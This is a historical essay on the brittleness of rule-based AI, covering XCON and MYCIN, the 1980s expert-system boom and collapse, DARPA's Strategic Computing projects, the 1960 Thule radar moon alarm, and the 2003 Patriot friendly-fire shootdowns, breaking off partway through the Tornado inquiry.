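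XCON's record, as described in *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986), is better than one would expect of a brittle technology. Digital had tried three times to automate the configuration of orders with conventional programs. Those attempts failed at least partly because it was hard to see how the parts of the program interacted and hard to change them as people learned more. By 1986 XCON was configuring over 97% of VAX-11 orders, faster and more accurately than the manual process. Bobrow and colleagues had heard that it repaid its development cost every few months. It also freed Digital's technical editors from repetitive orders to work on the interesting ones.

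This took a lot of work. The prototype of 1980 had about 750 rules and a database of some 4,000 parts, and it made enough mistakes that Digital nearly cancelled the project three times. More than 50 person-years later, XCON had about 3,500 rules. Bobrow and colleagues break down some 2,500 of the additions by purpose:

| Purpose of the added rules | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Major refinements of the program's knowledge | just under 40% | 1,000 |
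| Handling new types of computer | 35% | 875 |
| New tasks, such as laying out cables | 15% | 375 |
| Minor refinements to the output | 10% | 250 |

About half of the new rules, some 1,250, were therefore refinements rather than extensions, and they outnumbered all the rules in the prototype. Even for a job with a definite list of parts, the first version contained much less than half of what the program turned out to need.

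The rest of the growth came from changes in Digital's products, which also made the program expensive to maintain. The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum said at a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers that maintaining XCON cost $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars (transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI*, 2018).

Rules affect one another through the facts they share, so they are harder to change than separate statements should be in theory. In a made-up example in the style of XCON, one rule puts any unplaced disk controller in the first free slot, and another does the same for network cards. Digital then brings out a tape drive whose controller has to sit next to the power supply. An engineer adds a rule that puts it there, but by the time this rule applies, a network card may already be in that slot. The engineer has to go back and add a condition to both of the old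 rules. Anyone who later writes a rule about slots has to know to include the same condition.

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of rules. An increase from 750 rules to 3,500, which is less than fivefold, raises the number of pairs almost twenty-twofold, from about 281,000 to about 6.1 million. Most pairs never interact, but an engineer who changes a rule has to find out which ones do. When several rules apply at once, the program also needs a policy for choosing between them, so a new rule can silently stop an old one from running.

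MYCIN's rules were more independent, but adding to them could still cause problems. The formula for combining certainty factors treats each rule as separate evidence, so adding a rule that restates an existing one raises the program's certainty without any new evidence. *Advanced Information Systems* notes that when MYCIN reached a wrong conclusion, the rules responsible were difficult to trace. McCarthy described the methods of the day for changing programs as "education by brain surgery". MYCIN's developers had to build a second expert system, TEIRESIAS, to help clinicians find and amend the rules behind a wrong conclusion.

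XCON was brittle in one of his two senses, because it was difficult to extend, but it is a poor example of missing common sense. Its engineers were adding facts about cabinets, cables and circuit boards, most of which Digital had designed itself. A store of everyday knowledge would not have contained details such as the dimensions of a new disk drive.

Common sense would arguably still have reduced maintenance costs. A technical editor who gets a new parts catalogue can usually work out most of the consequences without new instructions, because they know how objects fit into boxes. A program with that ability might have needed one new fact where XCON needed five revised rules. This is plausible, but nobody had built such a program.

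### Getting the knowledge out of people

Getting the rules in the first place was difficult, a problem AI researchers call the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Specialists often can't say how they do their work, so a "knowledge engineer" has to interview them, watch them solve real cases, write down rules, and show them the results. MYCIN's early progress owed a lot to this process, because Edward Shortliffe, the medical student who wrote the program, could quickly show the doctors what followed from the rules they had stated at each meeting.

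Bobrow and colleagues explain why collecting expert knowledge was slow. Organisations can least spare their best specialists, and textbooks leave out practical details because experts find them obvious. Specialists also differ in how they work. The builders of the Dipmeter Advisor, which interpreted oil-well measurements for Schlumberger, learned late in the project that their expert's style was very different from that of others in the field. For Pride, a Xerox program that helped engineers design the paper path in copiers, the team wrote more than 20 closely typed pages of design knowledge, with over 100 pages of appendices, before writing any code.

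Feigenbaum recalled asking the head of Fujitsu's laboratories in 1987 what message to take home about Japan's experience with expert systems. The answer was "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

Because of these costs, practitioners learned to choose their problems carefully. Bobrow and colleagues recommended valuable, bounded and routine tasks that take an expert an hour or two, because a shorter task probably had a simpler solution and a longer one probably needed too much knowledge. They told readers to avoid tasks that depend heavily on common sense, which they called a "tar pit", and tasks that involve understanding English, complicated spatial models, complex causes and timing, or other people's intentions.

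If developers followed this advice and refused any task that needed common sense, the systems that reached customers would seldom have failed for lack of it. Brittleness would instead have made the market smaller by keeping projects from being started, which a survey of finished systems could not detect.

Some expert systems failed because the task they were built for disappeared. Xerox spent three months on a prototype that diagnosed faults in a disk unit, whose repairs took up 30–50% of a repair group's resources. The project then paused for three months. By the time it resumed, the company had replaced the unit with one that had a single circuit board, which technicians could swap out. The prototype's knowledge was still correct but no longer useful.

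### The boom, and the people who doubted it

None of this slowed sales at first. Companies such as Teknowledge, IntelliCorp and Inference sold "shells", which were inference engines without the knowledge, and consulting to help customers add it. Brad Allen of Inference told the 2018 meeting that the company was taking in a million dollars a month almost as soon as it began shipping. He called this an illusion, because all the buyers were early adopters who wanted to find out what the technology was.

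The demonstrations were often modest. *AI memories*, a former investment analyst's recollections, describes IntelliCorp's standard one as what people would now call a simple dashboard with dials. Teknowledge often showed a wine adviser with 40 rules. A visitor who saw it could easily underestimate the cost of a program with 3,500 rules.

At the American AI association's 1984 conference, a panel discussed whether the excitement about AI would end badly. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) printed the discussion. Drew McDermott described a worst case for five years later, which he didn't think was very likely. The Pentagon's and Japan's big AI programmes would fail, every start-up would go out of business, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects to hide any connection with AI. Some people already called this prospect an "AI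 Winter".

Roger Schank of Yale University was gloomier. He was worried about large companies, not the press or the public, because they were setting up AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. He expected that when those groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to senior officials and research money would dry up. He also described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park just for expert-system companies and believed that an expert system contained everything a person knows.

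Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA, predicted a shakeout among both the makers of AI computers and the expert-system companies. John McDermott, whose group had built R1, was the most optimistic speaker. He argued that customers who got something useful, though less than they had hoped for, would simply become better informed. An audience member asked him to name successful systems other than R1. He listed several but admitted he didn't know how much their owners used them or how much money they saved.

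Ohlander's forecast was the most accurate about the industry. The panel's speakers mostly feared a gap between what customers had been led to expect and what inexperienced teams could deliver. They worried strikingly little about programs failing in unforeseen situations. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University came closest when he objected to the belief that 30,000 rules or a faster computer would achieve what a few hundred rules could not.

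### How the market came apart

Hardware was the first part of the industry to collapse. Lisp, the main programming language of American AI research, ran slowly on ordinary computers in the 1970s, so several companies sold expensive workstations designed for it. The market for these Lisp machines collapsed in 1987 because general-purpose workstations had become fast enough to run Lisp acceptably and cost much less.

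Brittleness doesn't explain why customers left Lisp machines for cheaper workstations, because an expert system had the same rules and the same gaps on either machine. If customers had been leaving because of the gaps, they would have had no reason to buy any computer for the job.

Some observers still saw a future for expert systems in 1987. The consultancy Butler Cox (1987), which had been sceptical four years earlier, urged managers to act and called expert systems an opportunity for business "now". d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins surveyed British companies and found that expensive workstations and their American software had made little difference in Britain. British firms mostly ran shells on personal computers, and the systems they used were relatively simple.

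At the start of 1990, Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* reported growing commitment among American users, though corporate computing departments were still sceptical. Cutter called its method "less than scientific" and relied partly on what vendors chose to report. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, and 97% of the papers it drew on had appeared since 1986. People publish successes more readily than failures, so the survey can't show how typical these systems were, but it does show that companies were still using expert systems after the Lisp machine market collapsed.

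But the software companies faded too. Paul Harmon, who edited the 1990 newsletter, told the 2018 meeting that the markets for tools on personal computers, mid-sized machines and mainframes all declined at about the same time. So the price of Lisp machines can't be the whole explanation either. Something was wrong with demand for the software, or with how companies sold it.

### What happened to the systems themselves

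The best evidence on this comes from Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*. Gill traced by telephone what had become of an important subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. Between 1987 and 1992, most fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third were still thriving.

Gill concluded that the short lives of these systems were generally not due to poor technical performance or a failure to pay their way. The most significant reasons were managerial:

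- Users didn't accept the system.
- The company couldn't keep the people who had developed it.
- The move from development to maintenance went badly.
- The organisation's priorities changed.

This seems to count against the theory that brittleness ended the boom. If programs had been failing sharply just outside their designers' expectations, we would expect technical performance to be high on the list.

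However, brittleness could be behind two of Gill's managerial reasons. Users may reject a program because it has given them a few confident but absurd answers. A company that loses its developers is in serious trouble only if nobody else can safely change the rules, which is quite likely when rules interact as XCON's did. Respondents may also have understated technical failures, because they were describing their own or their colleagues' projects and it is easier to tell a researcher that priorities changed than that the system didn't work.

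The survival rate is also hard to interpret by itself. Companies often drop ordinary software, so we can't tell whether a third is low without knowing what share of conventional business programs from 1987 was still in use in 1992.

In their own explanations in 2018, the pioneers mostly agreed with Gill that the technology could do useful work. Denny Brown of Teknowledge described a program that looked for fraud and mismanagement in the accounts of General Motors dealers. Shortly before its trial release, one dealer's bankruptcy cost the company $8 million. When the team ran the program on that dealer's old accounts, it detected the problem about a year before the bankruptcy. But Brown added that building such programs required graduates of Stanford's master's programme in AI, and few customers employed any.

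Customers who bought the tools without that help often got little from them. Douglas Lenat recalled that buyers of Inference's shell, ART, began by turning off its most powerful features because they didn't understand them. Those features would have helped a program keep track of different contexts and withdraw conclusions that no longer held, both of which brittle programs do badly. Some of the brittleness of commercial systems may therefore have depended on who was using the tools.

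Another barrier, according to Feigenbaum, was that research departments would happily try an expert system, but the departments that ran a company's main computers refused to. When he tried to move a product from research to computing at Shell, the computing manager was incredulous that anyone wanted to put Lisp on the company's machine. The manager was worried about an outage that could cost a fortune, not about the program's knowledge of the world.

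Harmon gave the bluntest explanation, that most companies never needed an expert system. He said that some did, but many more needed something simpler, and that this was still true thirty years later. Lenat and others at the meeting flatly disagreed, and instead blamed weak chief executives, overspending, or tools that were too hard to use. As founders and former employees of the companies, they had some reason to think that better management would have saved them. Harmon's view fits the selection of tasks described earlier fairly well. If a good task must be valuable, routine and narrow, require no common sense, and have a patient expert available, any one company may not have many of them.

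### Weighing the explanations

Inflated expectations are the strongest explanation for the size of the crash. Gill notes that the market, predicted to reach $4 billion, turned out to be about a tenth of that size. Steady growth to a few hundred million dollars would have looked like a success, but companies that had hired, borrowed and advertised for a market ten times larger could not survive on that revenue.

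High maintenance costs help explain why customers lost patience, but they mainly ended programs whose benefits were doubtful. Bobrow and colleagues had already seen projects end abruptly when someone belatedly worked out what they would cost to maintain. Yet companies accepted enormous costs for other software. Peter Friedland, a co-founder of IntelliCorp, pointed out that a large customer may spend three or four times the price of an SAP business system on installing it. Customers pay that because the system runs their accounts and they can't do without it. Digital paid $2.7 million a year for XCON for the same reason, and *A Natural History of Expert Systems* (1989) still rated it among the most successful expert systems.

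Brittleness contributed to the end of the boom in two ways that are hard to measure. It kept the market small by ruling out tasks that need common sense, which made the forecasts more wrong than they would otherwise have been. It also made rules hard to extend, which added to the cost of maintenance. There is little evidence that customers abandoned expert systems after a series of sharp failures at the edge of the systems' knowledge. The military's experience needs separate treatment because an enemy could create situations that the systems' designers had not foreseen.

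The two contributions also have different causes. The first is plainly about common sense, and Lenat started Cyc to remove it. The second, at least in XCON, came from specialised knowledge that kept changing and from rules that interfered with each other. The logical frame problem hardly appears in either. MYCIN doesn't predict the effects of its treatments. XCON does update its description of a half-built computer as it works, but like STRIPS it leaves the rest of the description unchanged, and nobody at Digital seems to have found that a problem.

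### Rules under other names

Rule-based programs outlived the companies that first sold them. In 1984 a manager from a large corporation told the panel that his group already avoided the words "expert system" and "AI". At about the same time, employees of the database company Oracle attended one of Feigenbaum's tutorials and told him they could put all of it inside their product.

Several of the old vendors later found customers for what they called business rules. Banks and government agencies have large manuals of procedures, and a rule engine can apply these automatically and consistently. According to Harmon, Wells Fargo once had about 300 people working on such rules. Feigenbaum mentioned tax software as another descendant of expert systems, and Reid Smith of Schlumberger listed programs that check card payments for fraud, manage Hong Kong's railways and schedule work in the port of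 Singapore.

Harmon explained that business rules were much easier to sell because somebody had already written the rulebook, so engineers didn't have to coax unspoken judgement out of a specialist. This removes most of the acquisition bottleneck. It also changes what counts as a mistake. MYCIN's rules were wrong about cholera because they left out dehydration, whatever its designers had intended. A bank's lending rule can be unwise or unfair, but it can't misdescribe the bank's policy, because it is the policy. Applicants whom the policy's writers never imagined still turn up, and a rule usually sends their cases to a member of staff.

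## What happened when the US military tried expert systems in the 1980s?

In 1983 DARPA began Strategic Computing, a programme to bring expert systems and other AI into military work such as flying a fighter, where a pilot may have only seconds to deal with a case the rules don't cover. The programme centred on three machines. DARPA cancelled a driverless scout vehicle, an adviser for fighter pilots never reached a real cockpit, and a planning system for the Navy went into service at Pearl Harbor. The two failures had more to do with slow computers, poor perception and lack of demand than with unforeseen situations. Critics of the programme took their main example of an unforeseen situation from 1960, when the radar at Thule reported the rising moon as a missile attack.

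### Three machines to sell a programme

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund general advances in chips, parallel computers and AI software and let applications emerge from them. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only for something more concrete. According to a history published by the Good Science Project, Cooper built the proposal around an Autonomous Land Vehicle for the Army, a Pilot's Associate for the Air Force and a Battle Management system for the Navy. Fear of Japan's new AI programme also helped to sell it. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) puts total spending at more than $1 billion between 1983 and 1993.

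The Pentagon's advisers supported the plan but warned that it would be hard. The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) compared a typical laboratory demonstration with a life-or-death military system. The demonstration might have 100 rules and 10,000 items in its database, and could take a day to respond. The military system would need 10,000 rules, 10 million items and a response within a second. Until shortly before the report, expert systems had cost about $1,000 per rule, so at that price the rules alone would cost $10 million.

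The board also warned against assuming that anyone knew exactly how to give a vehicle adequate vision, let a pilot converse freely with a computer, or make a program understand a changing battle. Researchers could solve only "primitive toy problems" in these areas. Faster hardware would help, but the board expected the AI techniques to be the slowest part of the work.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

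DARPA wanted a scout vehicle that could travel more than thirty miles across a battlefield at nearly forty miles an hour, choose its own route and avoid obstacles. It estimated that this would take a computer that could run at least 10 billion instructions a second, while ordinary machines ran 30 or 40 million. The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the vehicle, and the University of Maryland supplied the first vision software.

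In the first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle followed a road for about 1,000 metres in about 1,000 seconds. According to the Good Science Project, one program found the edges of the road in each video image, calculated the centre line and built a three-dimensional model of the scene. A second program compared this model with earlier ones. If the new model looked unreliable, the program steered along a more plausible path based on the earlier images. This fallback also kept the vehicle moving when it outran its slow image processing. The vehicle used current images for about 85% of the course and the fallback for the rest.

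The fallback relied on much the same assumption as a STRIPS planner, that anything the program has no new information about is unchanged. This was safe on an empty test road, but a battlefield road might have a new crater in it.

The vehicle kept passing its tests. In November 1985, it drove at 10 km/h without the fallback, using a laser range finder and a stored map of the track. In 1986 it reached 20 km/h on a 10 km track with some obstacles. The following summer it drove across open country, avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks on a route it had calculated from map data and sensor readings.

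It was much less dependable between demonstrations. Its behavior varied from day to day with changes in light, shadows and the state of the road. The engineers had hoped for a single approach to vision, but it began to seem that they would need a separate algorithm for each kind of condition. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration road but failed in a parking lot.

The parking-lot failure is the clearest case of brittleness in the programme, even though parking lots were foreseeable. Martin Marietta had to pass frequent public demonstrations and sometimes spent six months preparing for one. This schedule led the company to fit the software to the next test, which made it brittle.

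After the November 1987 demonstration, a review panel met to discuss the project's future. One member, Takeo Kanade, called the project "too much demo-driven", though he wasn't a neutral judge, because his university, Carnegie Mellon, was building a rival vehicle. The panel's recommendations persuaded DARPA to drop the milestones. DARPA kept the vehicle as a test bed for researchers, but few of them used it. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and the test bed alone would cost another $3–4 million a year.

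The Army had never asked for a robot scout. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and white, and would make an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

### Pilot's Associate

The Air Force was much keener on its machine, which it imagined as a "virtual crew member". Early studies divided the work among five expert systems:

- Mission planning drew up and revised the flight plan.
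- Systems status monitored the aircraft for faults.
- Situation assessment worked out what was happening outside.
- Tactics recommended manoeuvres and countermeasures.
- The pilot interface handled communication with the pilot.

Lockheed demonstrated its version in a simulated cockpit in March 1988. According to the Good Science Project, the software dealt with a stuck fuel valve, made a new plan when the mission changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares. But it needed 180 minutes of computing for 30 minutes of flight. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force was alarmed, because much of the software wasn't running on the fastest machines available and the planners expected suitable parallel computers by about 1990.

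Combining the five systems was harder because each had its own objective, and they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. To take a made-up example, the tactics system might call for full power to escape a missile while the status system called for low power to save an overheating engine. Both sets of rules could be correct for the situations they were written for, but the pilot could not tell from either which danger mattered more. Lockheed's engineers developed a "plan and goal graph" to help the software infer the pilot's goal and give advice that served it.

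A second demonstration, in November 1989, included less perfect sensor data, and the Air Force kept working towards a version that could fly. By about 1991 it was clear that this wouldn't happen. The software still couldn't recognise certain manoeuvres or accurately predict the resulting positions. Captain Sheila Banks and Major Carl Lizza, who ran the project for the Air Force, wrote that it had often needed technology that didn't exist, including methods for reasoning under uncertainty, modelling the pilot and checking that a knowledge-based system was sound.

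### Battle Management at Pearl Harbor

The Navy's project produced one system for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters and another for use aboard ship. The headquarters system also had five expert systems, but its developers tested them very differently. They set up a test bed in a room near the operational headquarters at Pearl Harbor, gave it the same live data as the headquarters, and isolated it so that a mistake couldn't affect real operations. Naval officers tried it and told the developers what needed to change.

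The first of these expert systems arrived in June 1986 and was soon helping to monitor ships across the Pacific. By 1987, according to the Good Science Project, it could cut some tasks from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes. The shipboard system went on a six-month tour in 1986. It couldn't yet work in real time, but the Navy found it useful enough to continue.

Many of the university researchers on the shipboard project had no security clearance, so they couldn't see the Navy's real data. They developed their software with fabricated data and gave the Navy a new version to try twice a year. This worked well enough, which suggests that the real data was regular enough for people who had never seen it to anticipate most of what it contained.

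### Why the programme faded

Speed was the easiest problem to fix. Pilot's Associate needed a computer about six times faster, and within a few years the industry could supply one. But a faster computer would not have enabled the software to recognise the manoeuvres it missed. Salisbury concludes that more computing power did not solve the programme's central problems, despite researchers' hopes at the start of the decade.

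Perception was a more serious obstacle. The vehicle's engineers had anticipated shadows, and Lockheed's had anticipated enemy manoeuvres, but neither team had a dependable way to detect them from sensor data. Adding rules about what to do in a shadow doesn't help a program that classifies the shadow as the edge of the road.

Funding and military demand also mattered. DARPA lost $47.5 million when Congress cut Pentagon research at the end of 1985, and further cuts followed. The land vehicle project might have survived despite the vehicle's poor vision if the Army had wanted it the way the Air Force wanted Pilot's Associate. By 1990 the programme's original AI goals had disappeared from DARPA's plans.

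Saul Amarel, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1985, doubted that anyone could build the general-purpose systems the programme had promised. Researchers could build a knowledge-based system for one environment but had trouble using it in another. For example, a vision system designed for driving was no use in a factory. This lack of generality is hard to separate from brittleness because brittle systems usually have it too, but a driving system that fails in a factory hasn't failed at the job it was designed for.

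None of the three machines faced an enemy trying to defeat it. The land vehicle drove on test grounds, Pilot's Associate flew in simulations, and the Navy's systems worked in peacetime. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how well rules would work in a battle that the people who wrote them hadn't imagined.

### The critics' case

Computer scientists had raised that question as soon as DARPA announced the programme. In 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman criticised it on behalf of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that opposed handing critical military decisions to computers. They argued mainly that battle constantly produces situations for which nobody has written rules. A program may act inappropriately in those situations, and in war nobody may have time to correct it. They also thought DARPA had promised too much, and Salisbury quotes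 their complaint of "unwarranted optimism".

Terry Winograd, an AI pioneer at Stanford who had become a critic of the field, belonged to the same group. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported Winograd's worry that expert systems separate experts from the unforeseen consequences of their decisions. A tactician who writes a rule isn't there to correct the program when it applies the rule two years later in a way he didn't intend. Winograd was particularly worried about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles, and cited the Thule alarm as a warning. He believed expert systems would greatly increase the potential for such errors.

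The Defense Science Board admitted that nobody knew how to make software understand a changing battle, which supports part of the critics' case. But the critics were predicting what would happen in combat, and Strategic Computing never produced a machine that could test the prediction. Their best evidence was an incident involving a much simpler system.

### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) radar at Thule had been operational for less than a week. Each of its four fixed antennas swept two flat fans of beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. A missile from the Soviet Union would rise through the lower fan and then the upper one, and computers would use the readings to estimate its path and where it would land.

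The moon rose through the same two fans. Its distance was roughly 80 times the radar's range of 2,500 nautical miles, but it could still cause a false reading. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return. If a radar has sent out more pulses by then, the echo can look like one of those pulses returning from a much closer object.

Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Defense Command's official account, records that the moon set off a level-five alarm at NORAD, the highest level at the time. The system reported an object in the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, one in the upper fan. Planners estimated a missile's entire flight from the Soviet Union at 33 to 46 minutes, so this climb was suspiciously slow. But the system was supposed to give at least 15 minutes' warning, so nobody could safely wait 20 minutes for the second report.

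Accounts differ on what the officers did next. In Smith's version, they relied on common sense, considering that Khrushchev was in New York, international tension wasn't especially high, and the radar was new. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* instead describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on runways. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, notes that some versions describe calm officers and others describe panic.

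According to Ray, NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the system predicted no impacts. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, also reports that no impact points appeared and that both NORAD and the bomber command treated the alarm as false. These two studies are probably the better evidence. Official historians may prefer a calm story, but both studies were originally secret, so Ray and Wainstein's team had little reason to reassure the public.

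What the incident shows about common sense depends on why the officers dismissed the alarm. If they did so because Khrushchev was in New York, they were using political knowledge that no radar program contained. If they did so because the computer had predicted no impacts, they were relying on the system's own output, and a designer could have written a rule that kept the alarm at a lower level until the computer predicted an impact. The officers may well have used both, but the official accounts mention only the lack of predicted impacts.

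The designers had considered natural sources of false alarms. According to Ray's summary, the Air Force required them in 1957 to reject echoes from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Radar engineers also knew that the moon reflected radar. According to a Pentagon assessment, DDR&E (1961), receiving an echo from it had seemed remarkable only a few years earlier. The necessary facts were available, but apparently nobody connected them in time, so people can have the relevance problem too, even with years to think.

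Money may also have played a part. The original plan included a second type of radar at Thule that could track individual objects and reduce false alarms. The Air Force opened the site without it to stay within a spending limit, and construction of the first such radar began only in the month of the moon alarm. The tracking radar might not have filtered out the moon, but it would have given the officers another way to check.

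Engineers soon found a way to keep echoes from the moon out of the computer. Then electrical interference from vehicles near the antennas caused false reports, so they fitted the vehicles with suppressors. After that, satellites and their debris set off alarms in both fans, and the engineers modified the system again in July 1961. The Air Force had ordered BMEWS within weeks of the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, so it already knew about satellites when it wrote the requirement. Each repair worked, but the engineers made it only after a false alarm. They could safely learn this way only because people decided whether to send the bombers.

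### What a proof of correctness leaves out

Smith used the Thule alarm to argue that a proof can show that a program fits its designers' model but not that the model fits the world (see the opening section). One of Smith's examples shows that a proved program can easily go wrong even in arithmetic.

Suppose you want a program that splits a number into two factors. You specify that, given C, it must produce A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes the program, and a mathematician proves that it always meets the specification. You enter 14, expecting 2 and 7, and get 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but you forgot to specify that neither factor may be 1. You add that condition, and the next program returns −1 and −14.

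Smith therefore thought "correctness" was a misleading word for what such proofs establish. He preferred "relative consistency", because they show only that two descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. He still considered the exercise useful, because writing the descriptions can expose muddled thinking.

The factoring mistake is easy to find, because anyone can try the program on 14. Specifications for objects in the world are harder to complete. Smith imagined ordering a refrigerator from a supplier who will deliver anything that satisfies the contract. You specify its temperature, volume, power consumption and cost, but you probably don't write that it must not throw things across the kitchen when the door opens. A human supplier would fill that in from common sense, but a program has only what its programmers put into it.

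Smith's argument is sound, but critics of military AI sometimes needed a stronger one. He showed that no proof can guarantee a program will behave well in the world, but did not show that programs will fail often. He accepted that the argument also applies to people, since human reasoning depends on simplified models too. He thought a person with seconds to decide whether to destroy Europe should worry us for much the same reasons as a machine, and suggested that arms negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

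### Where rules suited the job

Smith borrowed from Winograd the idea of a "systematic domain", in which people have already clearly defined the relevant objects, properties and relationships. Warehouse inventories are systematic, as are, to a lesser extent, the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport. Negotiations and other dealings with people who have their own intentions are much less so. This distinction helps explain why some military programs of the period did well.

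The best-known success is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, which US planners used during the 1991 Gulf War to organise the movement of troops and equipment. Staff edited a list of units, cargoes, ports and dates, and the software helped them work out whether the available ships and aircraft could deliver everything on time. If they couldn't, staff changed the plan and tried again.

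This work suited hand-written rules and calculations because military staff had already catalogued the ships, aircraft and loads, along with most of the relevant numbers, such as weights and travel times. The constraints were also easy to state. For example, a ship can't carry more than its capacity, and cargo can't leave a port before it arrives there. Planners could inspect a schedule before anyone acted on it, so an absurd result would usually waste only some time. The Navy's system at Pearl Harbor had similar advantages, because it handled reports about known ships and its users were experienced officers.

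DART and the Pearl Harbor system are good evidence that rule-based methods had military uses, but weaker evidence that they weren't brittle, because people supplied the knowledge the software lacked. If a port's cranes broke down, the planning software wouldn't detect it from a list of ships and dates. Someone had to hear about the cranes, realise that they mattered, and enter a new capacity for the port.

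An enemy can also disrupt a logistics plan by sinking a ship or closing a port, but the planning staff can enter the loss in the list and run the software again. Pilot's Associate had to work out what an enemy aircraft was doing from its movements, which the enemy pilot had good reason to make misleading.

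## Did hand-written rules cause Patriot to shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

During the 2003 Iraq war, batteries of the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Each time, the battery's screens showed an incoming missile. Hand-written rules contributed to both losses, most clearly the Tornado's, but so did a dead transponder, missing radio equipment, a badly worded order and crews who had learned to trust the machine. The rules mainly lacked knowledge about this particular war, not the everyday knowledge that Lenat built Cyc to supply.

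### How Patriot classifies what it detects

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where two soldiers watch computer displays. For each object the radar follows, the computer keeps a track, which is a running record of its position and movement. The computer compares the track's speed, height and descent with stored criteria for different threats and displays the matching symbol. One symbol stands for a ballistic missile and another for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions and so directly threatens the battery.

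The computer also uses identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends out a signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies with a code. Coalition aircraft over Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, a missing reply is one of the characteristics by which Patriot identifies hostile missiles. Without its numerical limits, the rule for an anti-radiation missile would look roughly like this:

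- If the object is descending towards the battery,
- and its speed and height are in the range for anti-radiation missiles,
- and it does not answer the IFF signal,
- then classify it as an anti-radiation missile.

The third condition works much like the closed-world assumption. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the rule treats silence the same way whether it comes from a missile, an enemy aircraft, or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or a code the battery doesn't have.

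In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley complains that automatic mode gives operators few points at which they can influence the computer's decisions. In either mode, a launcher has to be switched from standby to ready before it can fire.

### An automatic mode from a nuclear defence system

Hawley, who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, once asked an engineer at the main contractor where the automatic mode's logic had come from. The engineer said they had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles. Safeguard was meant to stop the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, and once somebody gave permission to start, the computer ran most of the battle. Hawley considers that a reasonable design for Safeguard, but Patriot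 works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes in identification are considerably more likely.

Early studies, in which Hawley took part, supported the view that the automatic mode was too brittle to use against conventional air threats. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was that units should not use the mode. It stayed in the system because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

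In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles came in too fast for people to take part in every step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the Army first claimed to have intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds it targeted. It later reduced the claim to 24, and a congressional study found good evidence for four at most. Hawley believes the apparent success made the Army complacent. It went on to shorten training and use less experienced crews, and it ignored his 1992 paper warning against reliance on automatic mode.

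Hawley is describing his own foresight here, but a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005) reached a similar conclusion about the design. It found that a largely automatic system, run by operators trained to trust its software, would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for Iraq in 2003. Patriot units there were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. In thirty days they engaged nine ballistic missiles, almost certainly destroying all of them, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

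When sorties outnumber missiles this heavily, even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. If Patriot had misclassified only one sortie in 1,000 as a missile, it would have reported 41 false missiles along with the nine real ones, and fewer than one missile symbol in five would have been genuine.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait early on 23 March 2003, local time. The RAF's Board of Inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. Its account, as the Ministry of Defence summarised it, runs as follows:

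1. Before the engines started, ground crew checked the Mode 4 transponder and found it working. It later failed, most likely because it lost power. The cockpit did not display every failure of this kind, so the airmen didn't know, although the navigator checked the IFF switches at the right times.
2. A Patriot battery in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. It had no Mode 1 codes.
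3. The Tornado began its descent, following the published speeds and heights. Patriot's criteria were meant to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were therefore very broad. The descent met them, and the screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery.
4. The battery sent an IFF signal and got no reply.
5. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and the rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence. They launched, and the missile killed both airmen.

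The Board listed many contributory factors but was more certain about some than others.

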